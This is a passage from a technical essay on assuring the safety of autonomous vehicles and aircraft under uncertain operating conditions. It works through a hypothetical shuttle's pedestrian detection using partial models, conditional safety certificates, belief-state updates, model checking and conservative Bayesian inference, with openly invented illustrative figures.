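*Partial Models* (Famelis, Salay and Chechik, 2012) deals with the case where only one version of a system will exist and the designers don't yet know which, unlike a product line, where all the versions are meant to exist. The designers mark each element of a partial model as present, absent or "maybe", and add a formula that gives the allowed combinations of the "maybe" elements. Each allowed combination produces one complete model.

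Their example is a file-sharing program. The team has three ideas for what happens after a download, and hasn't decided whether users may restart a finished download, so there are six possible designs. The property "no state is a dead end" holds in all six, so the answer is "true". "Users can always cancel" holds in four, so the answer is "maybe". The method gets these answers by asking a logic solver whether any allowed design satisfies the property and whether any violates it:

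| Does any design satisfy it? | Does any design violate it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Maybe |

The solver also produces an example of a failing design, which helps the team see why it fails. If no design satisfies the property and none violates it, the model is contradictory and allows no designs.

The same two questions apply to lighting. If nobody knows the lighting, G2 is "maybe", because it is true in daylight and false in low sun. If a clock shows that it is the middle of the night, only one state remains and G2 becomes "true". Answers of "true" and "false" don't change when designers rule out more possibilities, so a team can rely on them while other uncertainties remain.

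When an argument combines claims whose answers are "maybe", it should keep track of the states in which each claim holds, because the "maybe" labels alone can lose information. Suppose the limit were 1 in 2,000. The ordinary camera would meet it only in daylight, and the thermal camera described earlier would meet it only at night and in low sun. If the lighting is unknown, each camera's claim is "maybe", and combining the two answers gives "maybe" for the claim that at least one camera meets the limit. Checking that claim state by state gives "true", because the cameras fail in different lighting.

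Famelis and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated models. With 50 to 200 alternatives, checking a property on all of them together was about 20 to 30 times as fast as checking them one by one. With five alternatives, it was about 2.5 times as fast. Building a new partial model from the alternatives that passed took at least 20 times as long as handling them separately when there were five, and was faster only in some cases with 200. The shuttle's three lighting states are few enough to list by hand, but sets of alternatives can grow quickly. In the researchers' case study, a single bug fix to a diagram editor led to 220 possible repairs.

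### Guarantees that depend on conditions

So far, the engineers have done all the checking before the shuttle leaves the depot. A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, leaves part of the checking until the system is running. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), a survey, traces the approach to John Rushby's idea of performing part of certification during operation. In a 2013 journal article, Schneider and Trapp described how to specify such certificates and turn them into models that a running system can evaluate.

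A ConSert is a certificate that links guarantees to demands. A guarantee is a safety property of the system, and a demand is a condition that its surroundings, including other systems, must meet for the guarantee to hold. According to *WAP* (2021), a paper on dependability records for connected systems, experts or authorised bodies issue the certificate during development, after a strict manual check of the safety argument. They must check every variant in it, including the demands and their implications. The running system therefore only works out which approved variant applies.

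Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, describes the certificates as combinations of demands, guarantees and true-or-false conditions arranged in trees. Software monitors collect evidence from the system itself and guarantees from other systems. If these satisfy the demands, the system can issue its own guarantee, which another system may in turn rely on. A certificate for the shuttle might look like this:

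| Guarantee | Demands |
|---|---|
| Meets the detection limit at up to 30 km/h | More than 1,000 lux, sun outside the camera's view, clean camera |
| Meets the detection limit at up to 15 km/h | Less than 10 lux, working headlamps, clean camera, and a guarantee from the city's lighting network that the street lamps are on |
| Stands at a stop | None |

The shuttle uses the highest row whose demands it can confirm. This handles dusk better than the presence conditions did. At 100 lux neither of the first two rows applies, so the shuttle waits at a stop, even though nobody listed dusk as a state. It now defaults to the cautious behaviour, whereas under the labels "night" and "low sun" it defaulted to the daylight argument. However, the shuttle also waits whenever a harmless sensor fault leaves a demand unconfirmed.

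The bottom row is hard to apply if the sun breaks through the clouds between two stops, because the shuttle can't reach a stop instantly and halting in the road has its own risks. The certificate would need another guarantee for the journey to the next stop, with its own demands. A false monitor reading could also select the wrong row of a certificate, much as the Cruise car's mistake about the impact led to the wrong response. The safety argument therefore has to cover the monitors as well as the guarantees.

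### Who chooses the state?

The two papers on product-line arguments use presence conditions for features that designers put into products, not for lighting or weather, so the shuttle argument above extends their method. Designers know a product's configuration because they choose it, but they don't control the lighting, and the shuttle may not be able to determine what it is.

This matters little for checks during development, because a proof that a claim holds in every valid configuration doesn't depend on who picks the configuration or whether anyone knows which it is. But while a product's feature model records a decision about what to sell, a feature model of the environment is a factual claim that needs evidence. Even the rule that night and low sun never occur together depends on how both are defined, because at sunrise a narrow street may still be dark when the sun first shines into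 the camera. A manufacturer can also stop selling an unsafe configuration, but if low sun is unsafe, the shuttle's engineers can only keep the shuttle from running in it.

Deriving the argument for the current state is much less safe, because it requires knowing what that state is. If the software misclassifies low sun as daylight, it selects G4 and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100. Every step in the selected argument is correct, but for a different state. An argument used this way also needs the claim that the shuttle never treats low sun as another state.

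*Software Product Lines with Design Choices* (Famelis, Rubin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for working with a set of possibilities. Companies keep product variants to serve different customers, whereas uncertainty about a design is temporary and the team means to eliminate it. Lighting fits neither description. It varies permanently, like a product line, but its current value may be unknown to the shuttle, like an undecided design. A design team can narrow its options to one, but the shuttle's list of possible lighting conditions grows again at dawn, so a G2 that was "true" at night can go back to "maybe" without anyone having made a mistake.

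The same paper gives a way to separate the designers' choices from conditions they don't control. Its method combines design options with product variants and can be used to check, for example, whether at least one design satisfies a property in all its variants. If lighting states take the place of variants, the same check shows whether one design works in every lighting state. The shuttle's ordinary camera fails in low sun, but the thermal camera misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in any of the three states. A design with the thermal camera therefore works in all three, and the shuttle wouldn't have to recognise the lighting.

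A ConSert relies on the weaker condition that each state has at least one safe behaviour. No single behaviour has to suit every state, but the shuttle must be able to tell the states apart. If its sensors can't distinguish daylight from low sun, the shuttle has to behave the same way in both.

The shuttle can combine these methods cautiously by keeping a list of every state it can't rule out and relying only on guarantees that hold in all of them. For most of the day, it can rule out low sun using an almanac and a street map, so it runs normally. When the sun is near the horizon and in line with the street, both daylight and low sun stay on the list, because cloud may or may not be blocking the glare. G2 is then "maybe" and the shuttle waits. It also waits on heavily overcast evenings, unless a sensor can rule out glare completely, because the list can't record that a state is very unlikely.

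## How are probabilities put on states and updated in operation?

A shuttle that keeps only a list of possible states has to treat a remote chance of low sun the same as a strong one. If it assigns probabilities to the states, it can run normally when low sun is very unlikely and slow down otherwise. The safety argument then contains a model in which the lighting is a random variable, and the shuttle's software updates the probabilities as sensor readings arrive.

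The simplest such model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. The next state depends only on the current one. For the shuttle, each step is one minute, and we assume encounters with pedestrians are spread evenly over time, so the shares of encounters are also shares of minutes. The transition probabilities below are invented, like the earlier figures.

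| Lighting now | Daylight a minute later | Night a minute later | Low sun a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.990 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Night | 0 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Low sun | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

In the long run, this chain spends 70% of its time in daylight, 25% at night and 5% in low sun, which matches the original example. A spell of low sun lasts between five and six minutes on average.

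The software can't read the lighting state directly. It receives only observations whose probabilities depend on that state, so the chain and the observations together form a hidden Markov model. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists the hidden state among the main difficulties in monitoring autonomous systems, since a stream of sensor readings doesn't uniquely identify the state. The software can instead keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given all the observations so far.

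### One alarm

Suppose the camera software checks the contrast of its images every minute and raises an alarm when it is low. The alarm fires with probability 0.02 in daylight, 0.10 at night and 0.80 in low sun. These probabilities are the likelihoods of the alarm. Each minute, the software updates the belief state in three steps:

1. Predict: use the transition table to work out the probability of each state one minute on.
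2. Multiply each predicted probability by the likelihood of what the software has just observed.
3. Normalise: divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one again.

```
predicted(s)  = sum over all states r of  belief(r) × P(r → s)
new belief(s) = predicted(s) × P(observation | s) / total
```

If the shuttle starts from the long-run shares, the prediction step leaves them unchanged. One alarm then has this effect:

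| Lighting | Predicted | Likelihood of alarm | Product | Belief after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| Low sun | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.51 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.079 | 1.00 (before rounding) |

The expected miss rate is the average of the three miss rates, weighted by belief:

```
0.18 × 0.0001 + 0.32 × 0.001 + 0.51 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0054
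```

The expected rate was 0.00082 before the alarm and is now more than five times the limit, so the shuttle should slow down. If the next minute passes without an alarm, the expected rate falls to 0.0019, and then to 0.00083 after a second quiet minute. A second alarm would raise the belief in low sun to 0.90 and the expected rate to 0.0091.

Keeping all three probabilities is safer than picking the likeliest state. If the alarm fired in only 45% of low-sun minutes, night would be the likeliest state after an alarm, and software that picked it would use a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The expected miss rate over the full belief state would be 4.1 in 1,000. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe picked one class at a time in this way.

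The alarm fires in about 8% of minutes. If, within each lighting state, a miss is equally likely with and without an alarm, those minutes contain 52% of all misses. A response to the alarm that prevented all of these misses would cut the overall miss rate from 0.82 to 0.39 in 1,000.

### What the argument must now claim

The calculation is only as good as the figures and the states that go into it, and each of these becomes a claim that someone has to support:

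```
G2  Goal: The shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians
    S3  Strategy: Argue over the belief state and the response to it
        G7   Goal: The alarm fires with probability 0.02 in daylight,
             0.10 at night and 0.80 in low sun
        G8   Goal: The lighting is always daylight, night or low sun
        G9   Goal: The lighting changes with the probabilities
             in the transition table
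        G10  Goal: The shuttle's response to each belief state is safe
             in every lighting state that is still plausible
```

An error in G7 does the most harm when the alarm is silent. If the alarm actually fires in only 20% of low-sun minutes, then after one silent minute the software puts the chance of low sun at 1.1% when it is really 4.2%, and the shuttle continues at full speed. G7 also depends on an unstated assumption that, given the lighting, whether the alarm fires in one minute is independent of whether it fires in any other. Dirt on the lens could set off the alarm every minute for an hour, and the software would count sixty independent signs of low sun.

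G9 is false as it stands, because the chain makes low sun as likely to begin at midnight as at dawn. The engineers could fix this by using a separate transition table for each hour, taken from an almanac.

G10 needs a threshold for "plausible", which should depend on how bad the response would be in the wrong state. Slowing down is probably safe in all three kinds of lighting, although the engineers would need tests to show how far it lowers the miss rate. Stopping in the road could be dangerous in low sun, because the driver behind may be as dazzled as the camera.

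### Checking every path through the model

Engineers can get some of the evidence for such claims from probabilistic model checking. A model checker takes a Markov model and a precisely stated property, and calculates the probability that a path through the model satisfies the property. For the shuttle, engineers might ask how often a spell of low sun begins with two minutes without an alarm. The alarm must stay silent, the low sun must last and the alarm must stay silent again, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.2, or 3.3%. Tools such as PRISM do the same calculation for models far too large to work through by hand.

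The answer is exact under the model's assumptions, but those may be wrong for the street. If certain streets cause the alarm to fail throughout a spell, the second silence does not add another factor of 0.2, and the probability is 16%.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) applied model checking to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. For each lighting condition, they counted how often the network gave each estimate for each true position. They used these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov chain of the whole aircraft, rather than modelling the network's internal workings. The network estimated heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

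They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each, provided it starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9:

| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
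| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One model from all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model is wrong by a factor of ten in good light and far too optimistic in the dark. Its average is misleading in the same way as the shuttle's, but this example uses real network outputs.

Watson and colleagues also deal with the case where nobody knows the order of the lighting conditions in advance. Suppose that, from any starting distribution meeting some condition, each kind of stretch has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a distribution that meets the condition again. Then over k stretches in any order, the probability of error is at most

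```
1 − (1 − ε)^k
```

With ε = 0.01 and ten stretches, the bound is 9.6%. It is sound but not tight, so using it may mean rejecting a system that is good enough. The method also draws a new perception error at every step, while a real network may repeat a mistake for many images in a row, as the shuttle's alarm might on certain streets.

The same kind of model can run on board. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges et al., 2026) defines risk as the probability of breaking a safety rule within a set number of steps. A monitor averages this risk over the belief state and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. The paper shows that this average minimizes squared error if the hidden Markov model is correct. Since the model is rarely exactly correct, the paper replaces its transition probabilities with intervals, and the monitor reports the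 highest risk the intervals allow. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu et al., 2025) uses intervals for a similar purpose before deployment and tests its method on automatic braking in a driving simulator.

### Dynamic assurance for a taxiing aircraft

In 2015, Denney, Habli and Pai proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers keep up to date with data from operation. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) worked out how an aircraft could calculate confidence in one of its safety claims while moving. They suggest using only numbers during a mission and revising the written argument between missions, because its readers are people.

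In one study, an unmanned aircraft taxied using a wing-mounted camera and a neural network of about 100 layers, which estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. The study assessed the claim that the true distance stayed below 2 metres, using a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with probability tables that repeats at every time step. (A hidden Markov model is a simple case.) The hidden variable was the true distance, divided into nine intervals. The software updated the probabilities of these intervals using their previous values, the neural network's estimates, the current image and a detector for unusual images. It also predicted the distance up to two seconds ahead.

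In one test scenario, the model gave about 95% confidence that the aircraft's offset was within 2 metres. The team treated this claim as false once the probability of a larger offset reached 30%, a threshold they set using their industrial partners' engineering judgement. The aircraft turned the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

In simulation, the Bayesian model had its largest advantage where the neural network was worst at detecting that the aircraft had strayed. Under an overcast sky, a network trained only in clear weather detected 1% of the positions beyond the 2-metre limit. The Bayesian model detected 99%, but it also wrongly rejected 20% of the positions within the limit. With a network trained in both clear and overcast weather, the Bayesian model made no errors in three test environments.

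This comparison favours the Bayesian model somewhat. The model had its own image classifier, built from about 37,000 images, and a detector for unusual images that the original system may not have had. Its better results could therefore come from this second assessment of each image as much as from the belief update. Asaadi and colleagues call their validation "admittedly not exhaustive" and leave the reliability of the model's own software to later work. That reliability matters because the software can command the aircraft to keep going.

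Denney and Pai (2024) moved from single missions to the lifetime of a system in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They define dynamic assurance as continued, justified confidence that the risk in operation matches the level that the authorities approved. Their main concern is practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. For example, the shuttle's operator, tired of slow journeys, might make the low-contrast alarm less sensitive. The claim in G7 would then be false from the first day, even if months passed without a collision.

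Denney and Pai also derive targets for particular conditions. In their example, the overall target is at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations. For a context that accounts for 10% of operations, the target becomes one in 100,000. A million operations include 100,000 in this context, so this target uses up the one excursion allowed. If ten such contexts each received the same target, the permitted overall rate would be ten times the overall target. Engineers who set a target for each state have to check that the targets, weighted by how often the states occur, add up to no more than the overall target.

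Herd, Kelly and Trapp's *CUBICS* (2026) proposes keeping a separate performance record for every combination of conditions and weighting each record by the believed probability that its conditions currently hold. In a test on a large public set of driving images, an object detector found 65% of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure is uncertain because it rests on so few cases, and the method shows that uncertainty next to the estimate.

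When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each new result between the possible situations according to how likely each was before the result. If the shuttle missed a pedestrian after the alarm above, 51% of the miss would go to low sun and 18% to daylight. But a miss is also evidence of low sun, and applying Bayes' rule to it as well would assign 94% to low sun and 0.3% to daylight. CUBICS's rule therefore makes low sun look safer than it is and daylight look more dangerous. Similarly, when Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear daylight to snowy nights and foggy dawns, the estimates for these harder conditions became more optimistic, especially in fog, where there was little other data.

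In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) finds that existing numerical methods for assessing confidence in an argument as a whole can't account for evidence that changes during operation. He proposes verbal degrees of belief that can depend on live data.

### Risk beyond the sensors

The shuttle's belief state so far covers only how well it can see, but the danger also depends on what people nearby are about to do. Methods for dynamic risk assessment estimate this danger during operation. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) explains that designers of these methods have to choose which features of a situation to observe, project them into the future and rate the risk of the result.

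*SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) sets out a framework for estimating and updating these probabilities in operation, which developers can assure beforehand. Reich and Trapp argue that conventional safety assessment relies on worst-case assumptions about the environment, which prevent autonomous vehicles from performing as well as they could. SINADRA uses Bayesian networks in which features of the situation influence the risk. According to Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), most methods predict what other road users will do from their position and movement, while SINADRA also uses knowledge about the causes of their behaviour.

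This helps, for example, with a person standing still at the kerb. Suppose 1 in 100 such people step into the road, but 1 in 5 do when a tram is about to leave from the other side. Their speed is zero in both cases, so a method based only on movement would give them the same probability of stepping out. The tram multiplies that probability by 20. The low-contrast alarm multiplies the expected miss rate by about 6.6, so if the two effects are independent, together they make an undetected person in the road about 130 times as likely.

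In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) similarly estimate risk from the state of the system and its environment. They use bow-tie diagrams, which link the threats that lead to a hazard to its possible consequences and show the barriers between them. They tested the method in simulations of a car and an underwater vehicle.

These methods let a vehicle rely less on worst-case assumptions, but they also remove a safety margin. A shuttle that always expects people to step out is slow, but it stays safe even if it fails to notice the tram. Adler, in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, calls SINADRA promising but says it is still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough.

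### Seeing and doing

Probabilities learned from observation can mislead engineers who use them to choose a safety measure. After a minute without an alarm, the chance that the shuttle is in low sun falls from 5% to 1.1%. If the alarm is silent because a technician disconnected it, the chance stays at 5%. A causal model distinguishes the two cases because its arrows run from causes to effects. The first probability is P(low sun | no alarm) and the second is P(low sun | do(no alarm)), where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside.

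*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which relying on correlation leads to a bad design. Weather affects both the brightness of a scene and how well a camera detects objects. In the paper's figures, detection is better in bright scenes, but this association comes from the weather, and high brightness on its own makes detection worse. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened all the images would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Causal analysis leads instead to shifting the images towards medium brightness, which would lower the share slightly, to 5.39%.

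In Gansch and colleagues' method, experts draw the causal arrows and the probabilities come from data, because people are better at judging causes than at estimating numbers. Engineers may be able to reuse existing safety work for this. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds a Bayesian network from safety argument patterns and fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident.

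In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of both the environment and the system. They expect these models to support more rigorous claims about whether a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal version that combines logical constraints, probabilities and causes, so that a machine can check the conditions under which a system can operate safely. Its examples come from autonomous driving.

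For the shuttle, a causal model would contain the sun's angle, the cloud, the street and the lens as separate variables. A reviewer could then ask what else affects contrast, which is easier to answer than whether every kind of lighting has been listed, and might well prompt someone to mention wet roads. But if none of the experts thinks of wet roads, the model will omit them.

### Certain of the wrong state

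The most serious objection to belief states concerns G8, the claim that the list of states is complete. Normalising divides all the probability among the listed states, so an unlisted state always has a probability of zero, whatever the sensors detect. Suppose the list omits headlights reflecting off a wet road, a state in which the shuttle misses 1 in 50 pedestrians but the alarm fires in 10% of minutes, as on an ordinary night. Assume for simplicity that the lighting doesn't change. After 100 minutes with ten alarms, the software assigns a probability of 99.9% to an ordinary night, for which the miss rate is 1 in 1,000, and more data with the same alarm rate would raise that probability further.

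Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, make the general point that better calibration can't recover a hazard outside the hypotheses a model represents. They want world models to expose their limits and to check during operation whether their critical assumptions still hold. If an assumption no longer holds, the system should revise its plan, gather more information, wait or give up the manoeuvre. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments showing how often these checks would work.

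The update rule provides one check on the model. The total in the third step is the probability that the model assigned to the latest observation, which was 0.079 for the first alarm. If these totals stay lower than the model predicts, something is wrong with the model. For example, alarms in 40% of minutes over a whole evening would fit none of the three states well. This check would not detect the wet road, because its alarms look just like those of an ordinary night. The shuttle would need another sensor, such as a rain sensor, to tell the two apart.

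Another way to handle unfamiliar input is to spread probability more evenly across the possible states. Asaadi and colleagues report that their model does this, giving every interval of the aircraft's offset the same probability. But seven of the nine intervals lie within the 2-metre limit, so an even spread puts only 22% of the probability outside it, below the 30% threshold for rejecting the claim. Complete ignorance would therefore count as enough assurance to continue, unless a separate rule made the aircraft slow down or stop for unfamiliar images.

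The engineers could also add a fourth state, "any other lighting", and assume that the shuttle misses everyone in it. With an average miss rate of 0.82 in 1,000 in the listed states, the shuttle then meets its limit only if other lighting occurs in no more than 18 of every 100,000 encounters. To show this at 95% confidence, they would have to examine about 17,000 encounters and find no unlisted lighting in any of them. This is a lot of work, but it makes G8 testable. They would need a record of the lighting from a source other than the shuttle's classifier, because the classifier can only report daylight, night or low sun.

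## What if the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

The shuttle meets its requirement if low sun makes up 5% of encounters. Suppose the engineers counted encounters on only a few days and can't defend anything more precise than "between 2% and 10%", with any extra low sun taken from daylight's share. If s is the share of low sun, the overall miss rate is

```
(0.75 − s) × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.001 + s × 0.01 = 0.000325 + 0.0099 × s
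```

This ranges from 0.00052 to 0.0013. The limit of 0.001 lies inside the range, so a shuttle that passed on its point estimate may fail. According to the formula, the shuttle passes if low sun makes up no more than 6.8% of encounters, so the engineers should keep counting encounters until they can rule out a higher share.

The engineers have no evidence that every share from 2% to 10% is equally likely, so they have no basis for replacing the range with its average, 6%. With that average, the expected miss rate would be 0.00092 and the shuttle would pass again. But even if the shares were equally likely, there would be a 40% chance that the true miss rate is over the limit.

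### Sets of distributions

Imprecise probability uses a set of probability distributions when the evidence doesn't single one out. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. For low sun, these are 2% and 10%. An assessor accepts a claim if it holds for every distribution in the set, rejects it if it holds for none, and otherwise leaves it undecided. Belief functions are a special case of imprecise probability in which evidence can support a group of states without dividing that support among them.

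Ranges widen quickly when a calculation combines several of them. If the miss rate in low sun is also uncertain, say between 0.5% and 2%, the shuttle's overall miss rate lies between 0.00042 and 0.0023. The upper figure combines the highest share with the highest miss rate. If the engineers know that the two can't both be at their highest, they can remove that combination from the set and get a narrower range.

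The same idea applies to the Markov chain for the lighting. In an interval Markov chain, each transition probability has a range, and the probabilities of staying in a state and of leaving it must still add up to one. The original chain gave low sun an 82% chance of lasting another minute. If we know only that this chance lies between 75% and 90%, the average spell of low sun lasts between 4 and 10 minutes. The chance that a spell continues for at least ten more minutes is between 6% and 35%, compared with 14% in the original chain.

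Engineers using such a model have to decide whether the unknown probability is fixed or can change from minute to minute. For example, a spell lasts exactly three minutes if low sun persists twice and then ends. If the probability of persisting is fixed, the chance of this is at most 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 14%. If it can change, the chance is at most 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.25, or 20%. Allowing changes is the safer choice when nobody knows which is right, but it may lead the engineers to reject a shuttle that is good enough.

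### Learning from operation

Ranges can narrow as the shuttle gathers experience. Bayesian inference multiplies by a likelihood and normalises, as in the belief-state update, but over possible miss rates instead of lighting states. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over those rates. If the miss rate is x and encounters are independent, the likelihood of k misses in n encounters is proportional to

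```
x^k × (1 − x)^(n − k)
```

The updated distribution is called the posterior. The assessor's confidence in the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" is the share of the posterior at or below 0.001.

With plenty of misses, the choice of prior hardly matters. With none, it matters a great deal. Two common priors both aim to express ignorance. A flat prior treats all miss rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two ends. They lead to very different conclusions about the shuttle:

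| | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim before testing | 0.1% | 2% |
| Confidence after 1,000 encounters without a miss | 63% | 84% |
| Encounters without a miss needed for 95% confidence | 2,994 | About 1,920 |
| Expected miss rate after 82 misses in 100,000 encounters | 0.00083 | 0.00082 |

The Jeffreys prior cuts the required testing by about a third, although the assessor has learned nothing more about the shuttle. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) noticed the same saving in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review of ways to shorten road tests of driver assistance and automated driving. They concluded that real prior knowledge is needed to justify less driving, and that choosing Bayesian statistics is not enough. They found no standard way to turn experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, and small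 software changes can make that experience unrepresentative. Until a standard method exists, they recommend the flat prior, which gives almost the same answer as a classical test.

That advice prevents unearned savings, but a flat prior is hardly neutral. Before testing begins, it gives the shuttle only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its limit, even if engineers have spent years verifying the shuttle.

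### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference applies imprecise probability to the prior, so assessors can use the prior knowledge they can defend without inventing the rest of the distribution. Assessors state a few facts about the prior, consider every distribution that fits them, and report the lowest posterior confidence that any of those distributions gives.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before the test, that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. The shuttle then completes 1,000 encounters without a miss. The least favourable prior for the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" follows in three steps:

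1. The assessor must place 90% of the probability somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. A clean test is less likely at higher miss rates, so this 90% gains the least from the test if it all sits at 0.0001.
2. The other 10% must lie above 0.0001. Anything between 0.0001 and 0.001 would still count in favour of the claim, so the least favourable place is above 0.001.
3. Among the rates above 0.001, those closest to 0.001 make a clean test most likely. The 10% therefore does the most damage just above the limit.

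The prior now has only two points, and Bayes' rule gives

```
confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999^1000 / (0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000)
           = 0.8144 / (0.8144 + 0.0368)
           ≈ 95.7%
```

No prior that fits the assessor's statement gives less. But most of the 95.7% was there before the test. A miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 is also at most 1 in 1,000, so the assessor was already at least 90% confident in the claim. The amount of testing needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on that starting point:

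| Prior confidence in "at most 1 in 10,000" | Encounters without a miss needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical test, no prior | 2,995 |

An assessor with less than about 56% prior confidence needs more testing than the classical approach requires. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, because the assessor's statement is consistent with all 90% of the probability being at exactly 1 in 10,000.

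The method also does not protect against a wrong prior statement. The shuttle in the example misses 0.82 in 1,000 pedestrians overall and reaches 1 in 10,000 only in daylight. An assessor who took the 90% from the daylight test report would be confident in a false claim, and the shuttle would still have a 44% chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a miss.

### Road testing, and the first failure

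Researchers first developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, assuming that tests would produce no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to tests with a few failures and applied it to self-driving cars. The paper proves that the least favourable prior still has just two points, although the points move when failures occur.

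Zhao and colleagues used the 2013 US human driving record of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles as their benchmark. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches that record. Zhao and colleagues needed 69 million miles if they started with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if they started with 10%. They suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, but they say nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now expected of such cars.

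Suppose the shuttle fails to detect the pedestrian in encounter 1,001. The assessor now also needs a lower limit on the miss rate, say 1 in a million, because no real detector is perfect. The least favourable prior moves the 90% from 0.0001 down to that limit, where a miss would be very unlikely. Confidence in the claim drops from 95.7% to 2.4%, whereas the flat prior gives 26%. Getting back to 95% would take about 6,660 more encounters without a miss.

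The 2.4% figure depends on a lower limit that nobody has measured. If the assessor had set that limit at 1 in 100,000, confidence would have fallen only to about 20%. In the road-testing study, supporting the claim that the fatality rate is 20% below the human rate after 43 fatalities would take 79 billion miles, compared with 5 to 6.4 billion under the other methods.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior that minimises confidence in a limit generally doesn't maximise the expected failure rate. An assessor who reuses it to estimate that rate will get an optimistic answer, so each question needs its own worst-case prior.

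### When one encounter resembles the next

The calculations so far treat encounters as independent, but the shuttle often meets several pedestrians under the same lighting conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The assessor then states a prior probability that failures tend to cluster.

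Even a small doubt of this kind can eventually outweigh a long clean record. If the shuttle's assessor allows a 1% chance of clustering, the least favourable prior gives the following confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000":

| Encounters without a miss | Independence certain | 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100% | 92% |
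| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 38% |

The 1% doubt includes the extreme possibility that the detector will miss either everyone or no one throughout the test. If such a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing everyone, it has a 99.9% chance of a clean record however long the test runs. A detector that independently misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians has less than a 1% chance of getting through 50,000 encounters without a miss. As the clean record grows, the extreme possibility therefore becomes a better explanation for it than independent misses.

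Few engineers would believe in such a detector, but milder versions are realistic. A test in a cloudy month might contain hardly any low sun, and a faulty test rig might fail to record misses. Salako and Zhao point out that a few early failures can help, since a system that sometimes fails and then recovers can't be stuck in one mode. Direct evidence would be more useful for the shuttle. If the test log records hundreds of encounters in low sun on different days, the assessor can rule out an easy test as the explanation. The doubt also matters less if the system might be entirely free of faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a camera-based detector.

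### Which kind of failure was it?

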